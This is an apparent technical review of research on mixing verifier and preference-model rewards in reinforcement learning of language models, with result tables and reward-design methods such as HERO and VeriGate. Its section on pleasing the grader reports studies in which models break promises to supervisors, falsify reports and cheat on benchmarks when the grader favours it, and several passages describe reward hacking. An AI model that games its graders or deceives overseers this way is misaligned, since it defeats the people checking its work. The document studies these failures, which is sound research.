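Erosion can happen even if the preference model has no flaws. The reward could rise because chat responses were really improving, and the fall in Codeforces performance would then be forgetting rather than reward hacking. Tülu 3's largest model got worse at MATH during preference training, which is consistent with erosion, as is the result of Olmo 3's mixed run. But the spread of chat habits could also explain both results, and Tülu 3's smallest model got much better at MATH at the same stage.

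A simple test is to include more programming problems in each batch while keeping the preference reward unchanged. If correctness stops falling, the policy probably needed more training on programming. However, the extra training could also have corrected bad habits learned from chat, so this test alone can't identify the cause.

Two other changes to the run would do more to separate the explanations:

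| Explanation for the decline | Stop giving preference scores to programming solutions | Replace preference scores on chat prompts with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| The preference model misranks programming solutions | Decline stops | Decline continues |
| Chat habits spread to programming | Decline continues | Decline stops |
| Chat updates erode programming skill | Decline continues | Decline probably continues, perhaps more slowly |

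Random scores would keep the chat updates about as large as before without favoring any style. More than one process may be involved, which would make the results harder to interpret. DeepSeek doesn't report either experiment. If the run behind its plot used the published division of prompts, misranked programming solutions are an implausible explanation, but the spread of chat habits and the erosion of skill are both plausible.

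### Learning to please the grader

None of these cases requires the policy to represent how its responses are scored. A capable model might also learn to work out what the grader scores highly and produce it, which researchers call reward-seeking. The grader can be a verifier, a preference model or a judge.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behavior and a developer that wants the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.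 The measure of reward-seeking is then:

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the developer favors it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. The rates of promise-breaking were:

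| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what the grader rewarded, according to the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. As training went on, the models also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so they weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

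Højmark and colleagues didn't compare training with and without a preference reward, so their results don't show whether mixing the two kinds of reward increases or reduces reward-seeking. There is a theoretical reason to expect an increase. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This may be because a habit that helps only with geometry gets reinforced only on geometry problems, while working out what the grader rewards can help on every prompt.

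In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework can be used to test such arguments on real models.

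A run that mixes verifiers with preference models is more varied than one that uses only verifiers, so the hypothesis applies to it in principle. But reward-seeking is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's plot. A policy that was good at getting high scores from its graders would keep solving programming problems as long as a verifier rewarded correct solutions. Correctness would be more likely to fall on tasks where no verifier checks the answer, because a convincing wrong answer could score as high as a right one.

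It is unclear whether the o3 result generalizes to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways.

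A model that learns to please graders may do so only in situations that look like grading. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on benchmarks but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests from users. It complied with such requests when the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

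## Whether a preference reward must cost correctness

The decline DeepSeek plotted doesn't show whether preference rewards usually lower correctness. A better test is to train several copies of the same model, changing only the reward.

### Adding preference scores on mathematics problems

*Tulu 3* (Allen Institute, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind. The researchers ran PPO on GSM8K problems, starting each run from a model already trained with DPO. Some runs used only the verifier's reward, while others added a preference model's score to it. The researchers tried each version with six strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

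Runs rewarded for correctness alone did better on GSM8K. Adding preference scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all the institute's tests. The researchers titled one section "Do Not Use the Scores from RM" (reward model).

The paper plots these results without giving numbers. It also doesn't report how widely the preference scores varied, so a reader can't work out how often they outweighed the 10 points for correctness. More importantly, every prompt was a mathematics problem with a known answer, while later recipes mostly reserve preference scores for chat prompts.

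### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Verifier rewards are typically used with mathematics problems and preference rewards with chat requests, so a difference between the resulting models could come from either the prompts or the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated these effects by training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on several combinations of prompts and rewards.

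Each run used 5,000 prompts from one of three sources or a mixture of them. The sources were competition problems from MATH, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended requests from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat data. A rule checked answers to the MATH problems, and a small model checked answers to the web questions against the reference answers. The preference model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored the whole response without a reference answer.

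All the runs used PPO with essentially the same settings. In each iteration, the policy wrote one response of up to 3,072 tokens to each of 1,024 prompts, and PPO made four updates, each on a quarter of the responses. A run lasted 60 iterations, or 240 updates, and had no penalty on drift. The results without mixtures were:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | MBPP (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
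|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Preference | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Preference | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The two mathematics runs give the cleanest comparison because they used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. Training with the preference reward produced nearly the same MATH-500 score as training with the verifier. The chat run's MATH-500 score was even closer to the verifier run's, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The chat run also scored 31 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

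Small differences in this table mean little. Yin and colleagues trained one mixture twice with different random seeds, and its MATH-500 scores were 78.6 and 80.6. The 0.6-point gap between the chat run and the mathematics verifier run is much smaller than that 2-point difference. The verifier run's lead on AIME, 14.3 to 11.7, is larger than the 1.5-point difference between the repeated runs on AIME. But when they used the same recipe on Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat run led on AIME by 15.7 to 13.5, so the verifier run's advantage may not be real.

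The other 8B results followed the same pattern. The chat run scored 81.0 on MATH-500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.4 and 35.6 for the mathematics verifier run. On an instruction-tuned 3B Llama model, neither reward improved mathematics much. The MATH-500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with the verifier and to 47.2 with the preference reward on chat.

The chat scores depend on a model judge, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave lower scores throughout, but the chat run still led the mathematics verifier run by 21.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2. The chat run also still led on ArenaHard after an adjustment for length and formatting. However, both judges are language models and may share some of the preference model's biases.

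### Where the mathematics gains come from

To explain why a reward for good chat responses improved mathematical performance, Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model has learned something about correctness and sound reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the base model had faults that almost any sensible reward would correct.

The speed of the improvement favours the second explanation. In a separate run, a single pass through the chat prompts (four iterations) raised MATH-500 from 71.6 to 77.2, which is about three-quarters of the gain from the full 60 iterations. The base model also often failed to stop, with 25.6% of its ArenaHard responses reaching the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.4% after the chat run.

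The researchers found that training had not merely taught the model to format its answers, because only 1.8% of the base model's responses on MATH-500 had a sound solution with a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% in the chat run. However, the researchers counted responses that degenerated into repetition as reasoning errors, so part of this improvement could come from learning to finish a response. A run with random rewards, one of the controls that Gupta and Joshi recommend, would help to distinguish better reasoning from habits such as finishing a response, but the paper doesn't include one.

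The MBPP scores contain a possible cost. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and the three preference runs in the table scored between 56.1 and 57.6, while the verifier runs scored above 61. The chat run's scores over time look a little like DeepSeek's plot:

| Passes through the chat prompts | MBPP | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.6 | 82.3 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 61.1 | 81.1 | 45.1 |
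| 15 | 56.4 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Between the tenth and fifteenth passes, the chat score jumped and the MBPP score fell by almost 5 points, but the score on HumanEval, the other coding test, didn't fall. The web verifier run also lost 2.5 points on MBPP over the same passes. When the researchers replaced the preference model with a 4-billion-parameter one from the same family, the chat run finished at 61.4. This is weak evidence of harm, but a reason to try longer runs.

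### Preference rewards for models that reason

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested a preference reward on models that write a chain of thought before each chat response. They first fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 6,000 examples with reasoning. They then trained them with GRPO for 120 steps on about 7,500 requests from real users. The preference model scored only the final response. These are the results before and after the preference training:

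| Starting model | MATH-500 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 → 19.4 | 56.0 → 36.4 | 29.7 → 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 → 64.4 | 56.4 → 46.8 | 33.9 → 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6 → 45.2 | 72.3 → 57.1 | 34.5 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.6 → 65.0 | 66.4 → 60.1 | 33.7 → 50.5 |

Mathematics improved slightly in all four cases. In the last row, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had scored 74.6 on MATH-500 before any of this training. Fine-tuning on examples lowered the score to 62.6, and the preference reward then recovered a little of the loss. The finished model therefore scores below the original because of the fine-tuning, not the preference reward.

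All four models' scores on IFEval fell by 6 to 20 points. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the preference model, which does not reliably detect whether a response follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". A preference reward can preserve a model's performance in mathematics and still make it worse at another skill that a program could easily check.

The choice of preference model also affected general-knowledge scores. The Llama model in the first row scored 61.1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, before preference training and 61.7 afterwards. With a newer Skywork preference model instead, its average chat score was 3.6 points higher, but its MMLU-Redux score fell to 47.7. This drop seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that a strong preference model can maintain performance outside chat. It isn't clear whether the model lost knowledge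 or just became worse at giving answers in the format the test requires.

The chains of thought in this study were short, averaging about 260 tokens for the main Llama model. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied much longer reasoning. They fine-tuned models on long chains of thought, then trained them for about 800 steps on a preference reward. Responses could be up to about 12,000 tokens long, and the preference model had 72 billion parameters. The prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming.

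The 8B reasoning model's score rose from 71.6 to 75.1 on AIME 2025 during this stage, and from 56.7 to 67.3 on LiveCodeBench. The 14B model also improved on both tests. So programming can improve after preference training, the opposite of what DeepSeek observed. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition and wordiness, which leaves more of the token limit for useful reasoning.

The training setup encouraged more concise reasoning. The preference model normally scored only the final answer. If a response ran out of tokens before the reasoning ended, the preference model scored the unfinished text, and usually gave it a low score. The paper doesn't compare this stage with one that rewards only finishing within the token limit, so the preference scores may not explain the whole effect.

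The models got worse at following constraints here too. IFEval scores fell from 66.3 to 45.5 for the 8B reasoning model and from 69.8 to 56.2 for the 14B one. A later stage that rewarded the models for meeting constraints raised both scores above 80.

### Mixing the rewards

Yin and colleagues compared two runs on the same mixture, half mathematics and half chat. One run scored mathematics problems with the verifier and chat prompts with the preference model, while the other used the preference model for everything. This comparison addresses whether mathematics problems need a verifier at all if a preference reward on chat prompts does little harm to mathematics.

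| Reward on mathematics | Reward on chat | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Preference | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Preference | Preference | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The routed run did better on mathematics and worse on AlpacaEval 2. However, the researchers trained the mixture in the second row twice, and its other run scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME, which removes almost all of the verifier's advantage. The AlpacaEval 2 gap is more robust, since the other run scored 52.5, but there is no similar gap on ArenaHard.

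The scale of the rewards may have contributed to the lower AlpacaEval score. Unlike GRPO, PPO doesn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt, so in the routed run the researchers divided the preference scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's 0 and 1. They report no other divisor, and a smaller one would have given the chat prompts more influence.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried mixing the two rewards. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model with reasoning, they alternated batches of chat prompts, scored by the preference model, with batches of mathematics problems, scored by a verifier. WildBench, the third test below, is a chat test scored from −100 to 100.

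| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixed run kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and most of the WildBench gain, but less than half of the AlpacaEval gain. Every run lasted 120 steps, so the mixed run had half as many chat updates as the chat-only run. This difference alone could explain the lower chat scores, even if the rewards did not conflict.

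In this experiment the verifier clearly helped. Mathematics training raised the MATH-500 score by 5.9 points, while chat training alone raised it by only 0.6. In the experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, however, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as the verifier did. A preference reward can evidently bring out mathematical ability that a model already has, but how much depends on the model and the training recipe.

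### Which reward should come first

Yin and colleagues also trained on the two rewards in sequence, in both orders, with 60 iterations for each stage. These runs had twice as much training as the single-stage ones, so the fair comparison is between the two orders.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, mathematics | Preference, chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
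| Preference, chat | Verifier, mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Verifier, web | Preference, chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Preference, chat | Verifier, web | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

On mathematics and AlpacaEval 2, the reward used first had a stronger effect than the reward used last. The runs that began with a verifier finished with higher mathematics scores, and those that began with the preference reward finished with higher AlpacaEval 2 scores. ArenaHard doesn't follow this pattern, and the researchers trained each sequence only once, so it would be unwise to choose an order on this evidence alone.

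A preference stage does not have to undo the gains from a correctness stage. In the first row, the MATH-500 score rose from 79.8 after the verifier stage to 83.2 during the preference stage.

Developers of larger systems report conflicting experiences. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes a slight loss of reasoning ability when preference training followed correctness training, so the developers trained on both rewards at the same time. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same order, correctness first, for a model that handles images, to establish sound logic before turning to subjective preferences, but doesn't compare it with the reverse.

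Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade trains on preferences before mathematics. Wang and colleagues initially trained on mathematics and code first, but found that a model with preference training was a better starting point for mathematics because it reasoned more concisely and needed fewer steps to improve. They give no scores for the original order. Their argument applies mainly to models that start out wordy and repetitive, so other models may gain less from an early preference stage.

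The later correctness stages reduced the 8B reasoning model's chat performance. Its ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 after preference training to 85.8 at the end. Most of the loss came during the constraint-following stage, and the mathematics and coding stages changed the score by only a couple of points.

Bhaskar and colleagues give another reason to doubt that preference training can simply follow reasoning training. They applied their preference training to OpenThinker2-7B, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its average score on chat and creative writing rose from 37.4 to 40.5, still below the 42.4 that a plain Qwen2.5-7B reached with the same method. They conclude that adding chat training to a finished reasoning model isn't enough. But OpenThinker2 learned by imitation rather than from a verifier, so this is only indirect evidence about the order of rewards.

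### How DeepSeek's result can also be right

None of these experiments repeats DeepSeek's, and their results don't rule out the decline it observed. The runs differ in several ways that could affect the outcome, and researchers have tested only some of these differences.

Training length may explain the different results. The main runs in the two academic studies each used 61,440 responses. DeepSeek-R1's last stage used preference scores for 400 steps, or about 205,000 responses if the batch size stayed the same, including responses to reasoning prompts. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained for longer. Neither academic study extended its runs to look for a later decline.

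A short run can still be long enough for a policy to exploit an obvious flaw. Bhaskar and colleagues showed this by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to the preference score of any response containing the word "absolutely". The share of the reasoning model's responses containing the word rose from 1% to 96% in 70 steps. A model without reasoning took 100 steps to reach a similar level. So if the preference models in these studies had a flaw that was just as easy to find and badly hurt performance in mathematics, it would probably have shown up, though subtler flaws could take longer.

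Mathematics and coding improved in Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage, even though it had both long training and long reasoning. This suggests that neither is enough to harm correctness. However, Nvidia also changed many other things, including the preference model and the prompts.

Other studies have tested the effect of the preference model's quality more directly. Yin and colleagues tried preference models of three sizes from one family, and MATH-500 scores stayed between 78.6 and 80.0. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect when training a model that already reasoned at length. Using a 72-billion-parameter preference model gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than using a 7-billion-parameter one, though coding scores differed by less than 1%. The policy trained with the smaller preference model also tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses.

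A scorer that reasons may do better still. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used verifiable rewards to train a language model to judge responses, then used its comparisons as the reward for another model. They report better results on both mathematics and instruction-following than with either a conventional preference model or a rule-based verifier. A newer or more carefully built preference model could therefore explain why recent studies find less harm than DeepSeek did, but nobody has tested this by putting a newer model into DeepSeek's recipe. The MMLU-Redux result also suggests that newer models can have drawbacks of their own.

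Which prompts receive preference scores may also matter. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues included mathematics prompts in the preference stage, and AIME 2025 performance dropped by 2%. They removed those prompts because a verifier gives a more reliable reward for them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, however, the preference model worked about as well as the verifier for mathematics problems. A preference model may be good enough to improve a weak solver but still misrank a strong solver's attempts, though no experiment here varies the solver's strength with the preference model fixed.

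Finally, a base model has easy improvements left, and these could hide a loss in correctness. If better stopping adds 6 points and a preference reward removes 2, the score still rises by 4. The runs that put the verifier first partly test this, because the preference stage started from a model that had already made most of those improvements, and mathematics scores still didn't fall. But MATH-500 responses in the single-stage runs had a median length of around 500 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model after 60 iterations is far from the limit of what correctness training can do. The slight loss in HyperCLOVA X THINK suggests that the risk may be greater for a model with more reasoning ability to lose.

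A more direct test would start from a strong long-reasoning model, keep its verifier training fixed, and vary only the preference reward on chat prompts. It would need runs much longer than 400 steps, a control with random scores on those prompts, and regular tests of mathematics, programming, and constraint-following.

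## Letting the verifier take precedence

A preference reward did little harm to mathematical performance in several of these experiments, but a developer can't count on that in a new run. One safeguard is to design the reward so that a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, no matter how much the preference model favors the wrong answer.

### Conditional rewards

The simplest design of this kind is a conditional reward, which is the gate described earlier with a weight of 1. A correct answer earns 1 plus its preference score, and a wrong answer earns 0. In the prime number problem, the two correct responses earn 1.2 and 1.5, while the two wrong ones earn 0, even though the polished "78" has a preference score of 3.

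Like any such gate, this one can rank a correct answer below a wrong one if preference scores can be negative. A correct answer with a preference score of −1.5 totals −0.5, while a wrong answer gets 0. Using σ to map the score to a positive number first prevents this.

A very high preference score for one correct answer can also lead GRPO to discourage another. Suppose the two correct answers have preference scores of 0.2 and 10, so the four rewards are 1.2, 11, 0 and 0. The lower-scoring correct answer still ranks above both wrong ones, but its reward is below the mean of 3.05, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.40 and makes it less likely. Ranking correct answers first is therefore not enough to ensure that training reinforces them. σ helps here too because it limits how far apart the rewards of two correct answers can be.

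Making the second reward conditional on correctness keeps it from determining the update when every answer in a group is wrong, but it still determines the whole update when every answer is correct. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes this for a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. The answers in an all-correct group can get different advantages just because some are longer.

### A length reward that only correct answers can earn

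Liu and colleagues tested a conditional reward on their 7B model after finding that a smaller length weight changed little. In the new version, a response earned the length reward only if it was correct and within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any answer can earn the length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
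| GRPO, only correct answers can earn it | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, any answer can earn the length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, only correct answers can earn it | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the starting model's, but 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit, up from 0.2%. With GRPO, accuracy rose less and many more responses exceeded the limit.

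The benefit was smaller on the other four tests, which were easier. With GDPO, the condition changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. With GRPO, it lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the tests and made no difference on the fourth.

The earlier example, a group of 16 in which the only overlong response is correct, helps explain the gain on AIME. With a length weight of 1, the condition changes that response's advantage from −0.88 to 0.06 under GRPO and from −2.87 to 0.12 under GDPO, because wrong answers no longer get a reward for being short. Training still reinforces short correct solutions more strongly, but it no longer discourages overlong correct ones.

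The condition also made the length weight more useful. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily, which had not happened with the ordinary length reward.

In another programming experiment, they made the length reward conditional on passing every test and added an unconditional reward for code that ran without errors. With GDPO, the unconditional reward cut the error rate on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but pass rates fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, pass rates rose on three of the four, so it is unclear whether the unconditional reward did any harm.

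### Narrow bands for right and wrong answers

A conditional reward ignores any differences between wrong answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, proposed a method that keeps this information but limits its effect. Their method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), first separates each group of rollouts into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Within each of these sets, it converts the learned model's scores into positions from 0 to 1:

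position = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score in the set − lowest score in the set)

It then places each set in its own band:

reward of a rejected answer = −α + 2α × position

reward of an accepted answer = 1 − β + 2β × position

A tiny constant in the first denominator prevents division by zero. With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The four attempts at the prime number problem then get these rewards and advantages:

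| | "77" | "77" | Polished "78" | "75" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional reward | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| HERO reward | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Advantage, conditional reward | 0.77 | 1.21 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Advantage, HERO | 0.90 | 1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

The polished wrong answer now scores slightly higher than the plain wrong one and much lower than either correct answer. Negative scores are not a problem because only a score's position within the set matters.

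Every accepted answer outranks every rejected one if α + β is less than 1. The paper's definition allows each to be as large as 1, which would violate this condition, but the experiments used values of 0.2 or less. With both at 0.05, every accepted answer also has a positive advantage if fewer than 90% of the group are accepted.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight, which was between 0.4 and 3 in the experiments. The weight is larger when the learned scores vary more within the group, because Tao and colleagues consider such prompts more informative.

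The learned scorer was AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model trained on solutions with checkable answers. It is closer to a second, more lenient check on correctness than to a model of what people like. The experiments therefore don't show how well the bands would work with a general preference model that rewards clarity or tone.

### What HERO achieved

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. They compared HERO with training with the verifier alone and with the reward model alone. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and on two with answers that a program has trouble checking. GPT-4o graded those two tests against reference answers.

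| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easily checked | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easily checked | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easily checked | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
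| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Half of each | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. It also learned faster than the verifier alone, passing 80% on MATH-500 by step 30 rather than around step 300, according to training curves in the conference version by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026). On a weaker 8B model, HERO's lead over the better of the other two rewards ranged from 2.0 to 5.6 points.

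The paper's discussion gives 47.4 as the verifier's score on hard-to-check tests, but the table lists it as the score on easy-to-check tests. On the hard-to-check tests, the verifier alone scored 54.2, slightly above the reward model and well above the starting point.

The "hard to check" training set may also include some problems that are simply hard to solve. A problem went into this set if the checker rejected the solution generated for it. That could happen because the checker failed to recognize a correct answer or because the answer was wrong.

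Some of HERO's advantage may come from being more lenient than a strict checker. When Tao and colleagues replaced the checker with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model that judged each answer right or wrong, accuracy on the hard-to-check tests rose from 57.1 to 62.5, which is more than half of HERO's gain. Average accuracy on the easily checked tests barely changed, at 58.1.

### Which parts of HERO helped

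Tao and colleagues trained on easily checked problems and applied the learned scores to only one set of answers at a time to find out where the gains came from. The last column in this table and the next covers only HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests.

| Answers graded by the reward model | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
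| Rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, so the information a conditional reward discards appears to be useful, at least when the scorer is a mathematics reward model.

On easily checked problems, wider bands lowered average accuracy from 62.0 with a value of 0.05 to 60.3 with 0.1 and 59.4 with 0.2. On the mixed problems, 0.1 was best. Using a 72-billion-parameter reward model made little difference, with scores of 62.8 on the easily checked tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math.

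They also tried a plain blend of the verifier's reward and the learned score, without bands:

| Weight on the verifier | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |

The blend fell well short of HERO, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* presents it as a failure. But the even blend was about level with the verifier alone, which scored 58.3 and 61.0, so it neither helped nor hurt much. The paper doesn't report rescaling the learned scores before blending them. In other runs those scores averaged more than 30, and at that scale even a weight of 0.1 could outweigh the verifier's reward for a correct answer. HERO beat an untuned sum, and a sum with well-scaled scores might have done better.

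HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, and the researchers sampled one answer to each, so a score near 70 has a standard error of about 3 points. A difference of 2 or 3 points between scores could therefore easily be noise.

### When every answer is wrong

The bands guarantee the order of answers within a group, but they don't limit the reward model's influence when the verifier rejects the whole group. Suppose four wrong answers have learned scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. HERO stretches these scores to fill the band from −0.05 to 0.05. If GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of −3, 0, 3 and 6 would give the same advantages, and so would a band ten times as wide.

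The reward model then determines the whole update, at about the strength of an ordinary correctness update, even if its scores differ only by noise. Whether this happened in HERO depends on the advantage formula, which Tao and colleagues don't give beyond saying that they used GRPO. A version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, like Dr. GRPO, would keep these advantages within 0.05 of zero before HERO applies its prompt weight, compared with about 0.5 for a group split evenly between right and wrong. The narrow band would then work as intended across prompts as well as within them.

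The same division would cancel HERO's prompt weight. Yet removing the weight lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 60.8 on the easily checked tests and from 73.2 to 69.4 on HardVerify-Math. Either the implementation differs from standard GRPO or the drops are due to chance variation between runs.

Letting the reward model decide isn't obviously bad, because it usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For each group that contained both, by the verifier's labels, Tao and colleagues calculated the chance that a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one. The median was 92%, although in 13.7% of groups the chance was between 40% and 60%, close to a coin toss. This test can't cover groups where every answer is wrong, which tend to come from the hardest problems.

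Training with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems raised its average score from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. This shows a learned score rising while correctness falls much more clearly than DeepSeek's plot does. On easily checked problems, accuracy held at about 80%. The reward-model results in the main table show no such collapse, so they presumably come from earlier checkpoints.

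### Using the learned model only as a fallback

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a learned model only for groups in which every answer is wrong. Such groups are common. Before reinforcement learning, a 1.5B Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of a harder set. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. When all are wrong, a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, supplies the signal instead. Each step gets credit for itself and everything after it:

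credit of a step = its own score + the scores of all later steps in the response

VeriGate subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation, so different steps of one response can have different advantages. When all the answers are correct, the step scores have no effect.

The researchers trained on MATH and tested the 1.5B model on six mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their results gives:

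| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One reward from the product of the step scores, no verifier | 10.0% |
| The same reward, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every prompt, no verifier | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made a large difference to both ways of using step scores. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Dr. GRPO came within 1.2 points of VeriGate without any learned model, so the evidence for the gate is stronger than the evidence for adding step scores at all.

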